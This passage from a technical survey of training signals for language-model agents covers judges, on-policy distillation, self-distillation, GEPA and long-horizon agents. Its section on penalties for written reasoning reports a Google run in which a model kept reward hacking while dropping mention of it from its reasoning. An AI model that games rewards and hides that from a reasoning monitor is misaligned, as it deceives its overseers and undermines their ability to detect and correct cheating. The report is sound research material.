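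A judge can also get better at predicting outcomes while getting worse at judging steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct quickly improved its outcome predictions on mathematics, but its F1 score for judging steps peaked early and then fell. Fan and colleagues think it learned a shortcut for predicting the outcome. They suggest stopping training when outcome accuracy levels off and the judge's responses start to get shorter.

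When the judge chose the best of eight solutions to mathematics problems, its choices were correct 73.3 percent of the time, compared with 72.8 percent for the same model before training. The evaluation did not test a harder use of such a judge, which is to supply the rewards for training another model.

### Penalties on written reasoning

Much of what an agent writes in a long episode may be reasoning between actions. A judge could provide more feedback by scoring that reasoning, rewarding a sound plan or penalising an intention to cheat. But a model can avoid the penalty by cheating without stating the intention in its reasoning.

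This happened at Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
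| Words related to hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But if hacks rose 26 percent, as the associated features did, the number of unmentioned hacks roughly quadrupled.

In a comparable run where the penalty was computed without the reasoning, the model mentioned hacks about as often at the end as at the start. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the silence about hacks, although the run was small and did not produce a model that Google released. Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning, and gave the incident as an example of why.

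Turn-level methods such as GiGPO and TRACE avoid the most direct form of this pressure because neither needs a judge to approve of the reasoning. GiGPO's scores depend on results, and TRACE's depend on how probable the right answer is given the evidence. Developers who follow Google's policy can still score actions, tool results and finished work, but they give up potential feedback on a large share of the tokens.

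## October 2025 to late 2026: feedback on every token from teachers and text

Partial credit and step scores still reduce a stretch of work to a number. Methods published since October 2025 use richer feedback, such as another model's probabilities for each token or the error messages that appear during an episode.

### A teacher that grades every token

In on-policy distillation, a model called the student makes an attempt. A stronger model, the teacher, then reads the attempt and calculates the probability it would have given each token. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* trains the student to minimise the reverse KL divergence between the two models at each token:

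$$D(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)\right].$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student and $\pi_T$ is the teacher. The divergence is called reverse because it averages over tokens sampled from the student rather than the teacher. Each token gets its own advantage, $\log \pi_T(a_t \mid s_t) - \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$.

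Suppose a student is working out 5 + 2 × 3 and starts with the two tokens "First add". The student gave "First" a probability of 0.4 and the teacher gives it 0.8, so its advantage, using base-2 logarithms, is +1. The student gave "add" a probability of 1/2, but the teacher, which would multiply first, gives it 1/32, so its advantage is −4. If the student then answers 21, which is wrong, a pass-or-fail reward would penalise both tokens equally. The teacher would hardly penalise the 21 itself, because it follows from adding first. Thinking Machines Lab shows a real attempt in which the teacher penalised the phrases that led the student astray but not the wrong answer.

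The teacher needs only one forward pass over existing text. It can also grade an unfinished attempt, so the developer doesn't have to wait for a long task to end.

We can work out what a perfect teacher would add on a task that consists only of text. Take the policy described earlier that produces only the model's own successes, in their original proportions. By Bayes' rule, its advantage for a token is

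$$\log_2 \frac{\pi^*(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)} = \log_2 \frac{V(\text{after } a_t)}{V(\text{before } a_t)},$$

where $V$ is the model's chance of success from that point. A token that doubles the chance gets +1, and one that cuts it to an eighth gets −3. Over a successful attempt the advantages add up to $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the pass rate. This is the minimum change in behaviour calculated earlier, and it doesn't grow with the length of the attempt. Thinking Machines Lab describes distillation as teaching a number of bits proportional to the number of tokens, but most of those bits need not concern success. The useful ones are at the few tokens that change the chance of success.

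### What the 50- to 100-fold saving measures

The best-known result for on-policy distillation is a 50- to 100-fold reduction in compute. Thinking Machines Lab trained Qwen3-8B-Base on mathematics with reinforcement learning for 70 steps. It then used that model as the teacher for a fresh copy of Qwen3-8B-Base, which reached the teacher's level in under ten steps. Each step also took less compute, because distillation worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches.

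This comparison leaves out the compute needed to train the teacher. If training the teacher with reinforcement learning takes 100 units of compute, distillation takes one or two more, so a developer starting without a teacher needs 101 or 102. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that reinforcement learning uses most of its compute to find a strategy, while distillation passes on only the final one.

In another test, the student trained on 5,120 attempts at a single mathematics problem and roughly matched the teacher on AIME. The answer to one problem contains very little information, so nearly all of what the student learned must have come from the teacher.

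The company also used an existing model as the teacher. This raised an 8-billion-parameter student from 60 to 70 percent on AIME with 9 to 30 times less compute than the company estimated fine-tuning on two million written solutions would need. The factor is 30 if the estimate includes the compute used to generate those solutions, and 9 if it doesn't. Alibaba's Qwen team had earlier reported 74.4 percent on AIME after 1,800 GPU hours of distillation, compared with 67.6 percent after 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning.

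Distillation can therefore greatly reduce the training needed to copy a skill, but it requires a teacher that can already do the task. The student also has to be fairly close to the teacher at the start, because the teacher grades only what the student writes. If the student never tries the right approach, the teacher can't give it credit for that approach. Developers usually deal with this by first fine-tuning the student on examples.

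Feedback on every token can also produce a worse model than a final reward does. Gernitis, in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH for 100 steps with each kind of feedback. Accuracy rose from 37.5 percent to about 52 percent with outcome rewards, but only to about 43 percent with distillation from Qwen3-8B. The student copied the teacher's long reasoning until its answers hit the 1,536-token limit, and the teacher's feedback did not depend on whether the answer was right. The batches were small and the limit was tight for this teacher, so a better-tuned run might have narrowed the gap.

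Reverse KL also has drawbacks. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that it makes the student's output less varied and gives unstable feedback where the teacher is uncertain.

### The same model as teacher

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, did without a stronger model. Their method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), has the model reread its own attempt with some feedback $f$ in view, such as an error message. The advantage of any possible token $a$ is

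$$\log \frac{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t, f)}{\pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)}.$$

In one example, Qwen3-8B was asked for a Python function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and it wrote `range(1, n + 1)`. The feedback was "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model lowered the probability of the tokens that set the end of the range and left most others unchanged, without seeing a corrected program.

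The extra information comes from the feedback. An error message that identifies a division by zero, the line and the input rules out far more explanations than knowing only that the attempt failed. The model uses what it learned in pretraining to work out which tokens caused the error. If the environment returns no text, SDPO shows the model one of its own successful attempts at the same problem. This attempt adds no information beyond the rewards, so any improvement over GRPO must come from making better use of them.

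On 131 programming problems from LiveCodeBench, SDPO raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 27.9 to 48.8 percent, while GRPO reached 41.2 percent. SDPO matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. Hübotter and colleagues also tested a version of SDPO that averages the token advantages within each attempt, so that every token gets the same credit. This version still beat GRPO, though by less, which shows that the feedback text was useful even without token-level credit.

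SDPO can also learn before its first success, which is impossible with a pass-or-fail reward. The team chose nine problems on which Qwen3-8B had less than a 3 percent chance of finding a solution in 64 attempts. They updated the model after every 16 attempts at a problem. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution 53.2 percent of the time, compared with 41.5 percent for repeated sampling and 35.6 percent for a conversation that included earlier feedback. The team included only problems that at least one method solved, so these figures don't show how often SDPO would solve hard problems in general.

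SDPO depends on the model's ability to interpret feedback. Its lead over GRPO grew with model size, and it did worse than GRPO on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model.

### A retest on new problems

A weakness of the LiveCodeBench comparison was that SDPO was evaluated on the same problems it had trained on, although half of each problem's tests were hidden during training. Adhinarta, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?*, divided the problems into two sets, trained on one and tested on the other.

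| Model | Change on new problems, GRPO | Change on new problems, SDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | +3.7 points | −2.5 points |
| Qwen3-14B | +4.9 points | −0.5 points |
| Olmo-3-7B-Instruct | +2.6 points | −9.9 points |

On the training problems, SDPO led at first, but GRPO overtook it on both Qwen models after about 160 steps. The fourfold saving therefore measures how quickly a model learns particular problems, not how quickly it improves at programming in general. This matters less for the result on nine hard problems, where the aim was to solve those problems.

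Training Qwen3-8B with SDPO on one of four sciences also lowered its average accuracy on the other three and a tool-use test by 7 to 17 points. Training with GRPO raised it slightly.

Adhinarta and colleagues then examined the updates themselves. They proved that, for a single problem, a perfect teacher would push the model in the same direction as a policy gradient. As expected with feedback on every token, SDPO's updates were much less noisy than GRPO's. But on Qwen3-8B, SDPO's updates pointed partly away from the direction that would improve performance on new problems. Their cosine similarity with that direction was −0.17, compared with +0.12 for GRPO's, where 1 means the same direction and −1 the opposite. On the other two models, SDPO's figure was slightly positive but below GRPO's.

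The team also tested on-policy self-distillation (OPSD), in which the teacher sees a written solution to the problem, but the solution hardly mattered. In the original design, the teacher used a mode that reasons at length, while the student answered directly. The student's average accuracy on three mathematics competitions rose from 19.3 to 33.1 percent when the teacher saw the right solution, to 33.2 percent when it saw the solution to a different problem, and to 44.6 percent when it saw none. When the teacher saw the right solution but had its reasoning mode off, the student reached only 19.5 percent. The student had learned to reason at length, which it could already do in its own reasoning mode.

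One explanation for such failures is that a teacher that has seen the answer favours tokens that make sense only to someone who knows it. *DemoPSD* (2026) describes how a student can pick up these cues instead of reasoning that would work on other problems. Robert and Qader (2026) write in *One Symptom, Three Levers* that the teacher in self-distillation is better informed than the student but no stronger. Their review identifies the dominant failure as collapse, in which a model finds fewer and fewer ways to reason about a problem.

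Another explanation is that finding a mistake can take reasoning. *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026) makes this point about teachers that assign probabilities to existing tokens without writing anything. This fits Fan and colleagues' finding that a judge of mathematics solutions improved far more when it could reason first. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) has the model write a second attempt after reading the feedback, then trains it to produce such answers on the first try. This lets the model reason, but it requires a whole extra attempt.

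### Predicting what the environment will do

Patel ended his discussion of bits with the example of an entrepreneur starting another company. Most of her wisdom comes from what she observed and thought about while running her last company, and very little comes from the one bit that records whether it succeeded. An agent also makes many observations that a policy gradient never trains on.

In *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained agents on the results of their own actions, without any reward. At each point in an expert demonstration, the agent proposed several other actions, carried them out and recorded what happened. On a flight-booking site, for example, it might enter an invalid date and get an error message.

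The team used these records in two ways. In the first, the model learned to predict the result of each action by ordinary next-token prediction, then learned to imitate the expert. In the second, the model compared the results and explained in writing why the expert's action was better, for example that a $30 shirt exceeds a $20 budget. It then trained on the explanation together with the expert's action. The table gives success rates for Llama-3.1-8B.

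| Task | Imitation only | With prediction | With explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | 47.3% | 58.6% | 58.2% |
| TravelPlanner | 17.2% | 25.0% | 32.2% |
| ScienceWorld | 54.7% | 57.0% | 68.0% |
| WebArena-Lite (web browsing) | 4.9% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

The explanations needed to draw on what the agent had observed. When the model explained the expert's actions without trying any alternatives, training on those explanations lowered success on WebShop from 47.3 to 25.0 percent. In three environments, the team followed the training with GRPO, and models that had learned from observations outperformed those that had only imitated the expert.

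Observations could provide far more information than the final result. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps and each returns 1,500 tokens of new text. Predicting that text gives an error signal on 150,000 tokens. If the model learned 0.04 bits from each token, as in the earlier estimate for web text, it would learn 6,000 bits from one attempt. But a model that can predict what a command will return may still not know which command to run, and much of the text may be irrelevant to the task.

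Zhang and colleagues' method also needs expert demonstrations and a way to try several actions from the same point. *Counterfactual Distillation* (2026) built the prediction data for a baseline from a model's own attempts, so that data doesn't have to come from an expert.

### Rewriting the prompt instead of the weights

A developer can also improve a model's instructions without changing its weights. In *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025), a model ran a few tasks with its current prompt. A program scored each task and explained the score in text, such as a compiler error or a list of failed requirements. A model then read the record, identified what went wrong and rewrote the prompt. If the new prompt did better on the same tasks, the system tested it on a larger set. To avoid getting stuck on one approach, the system kept every prompt that was the best on at least one task and chose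 among them for the next revision.

For Qwen3-8B, the system used about 3,900 attempts per benchmark on average, compared with 24,000 for GRPO.

| Benchmark | Before | GRPO | GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 62.3 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 38.6 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.3 | 38.0 | 32.0 |
| Average of six benchmarks | 45.2 | 48.9 | 54.9 |

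The paper's headline figure, up to 35 times fewer attempts, comes from IFBench, where GEPA found its best prompt after 678 attempts. But GRPO made the model slightly worse on that benchmark, so the ratio doesn't compare two successful runs. GRPO also barely improved the model on HotpotQA in 24,000 attempts, which suggests the baseline was weak there. On AIME, where GRPO worked well, it beat GEPA by six points. Written instructions can describe a good search query, but they may do less to improve a model's mathematics.

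GEPA used most of its attempts to compare prompts and learned from only 79 to 737 per benchmark. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that smaller tests could reduce the number used for comparison, which would matter more on long tasks. If the same numbers of attempts were enough for those tasks, 3,900 attempts would cost about $29,000 and 24,000 would cost $180,000, at the $7.50 estimated earlier for a million-token attempt.

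### Attempts with hundreds of turns

Most of these experiments used problems that a model can finish in one answer or a few dozen steps. Hübotter and colleagues left agents to future work, and the first results with agents are mixed.

*From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) reports that when Qwen3-4B was trained as a multi-turn agent with self-distillation, its success rate on held-out tasks was 13 percent after five training steps and zero after 15. The model's choices became nearly random, and adding GRPO's reward did not prevent this. The paper attributes the failure to training the student towards behaviour it could not produce without the extra information given to the teacher. Training worked better when the student had that information during both the attempts and the updates, and its performance without the information could then improve too.

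Luo, Lai and colleagues (2026) got better results in *OPRD* with software agents that could take up to 200 turns. The student trained on its successful attempts by next-token prediction. For each failed attempt, the system wrote reminders based on the record of the attempt and the final tests, and showed them only to the teacher, which began as a copy of the student. The teacher saw a global reminder, based on the test results, at every turn. It saw a local reminder, such as a note that the agent had ignored an error message, for only one turn, so that the reminder would not distort its grading of unrelated decisions.

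This training raised the average success rate of a 4-billion-parameter model on three sets of software issues from 41.6 to 47.9 percent, and that of a 9-billion-parameter model from 50.5 to 55.9 percent. The agents worked without reminders in these tests. Using the teacher on successes as well as failures raised the smaller model's rate to only 46.0 percent. But the main results include no run with an ordinary pass-or-fail reward, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the reminders.

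Other work with agents also suggests that feedback should be local. *HINT-SD* (2026) applies feedback only at the turns that contributed to a failure. It found that an explanation written by a model after the attempt worked better than raw output from the environment. *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) shows the teacher what happened after each action and has it grade that action again.

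At least one company has used the approach in a product. Cursor trained its coding model, *Composer 2.5*, partly with short hints inserted where an attempt had gone wrong. If the model called a tool that didn't exist, for instance, the hint could list the available tools. The model with the hint then served as the teacher for that turn, and training also used the usual reward for the whole attempt. According to Pulse 2.0's *Cursor*, the company's reason was that a final reward becomes a very noisy guide when attempts run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

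Hints of this kind are easiest to write when the mistake is visible at once. When a mistake shows up only hours later, someone still has to trace the failure back to the turn that caused it before a teacher can grade that turn. Luo and colleagues' global reminders can give the teacher the final test results, but their agents took far fewer turns than KLong's. *On Policy Distillation* (2026), a note on a later study of the method, reports that token-by-token grading is surprisingly brittle over long horizons, even with a stronger model as the teacher.
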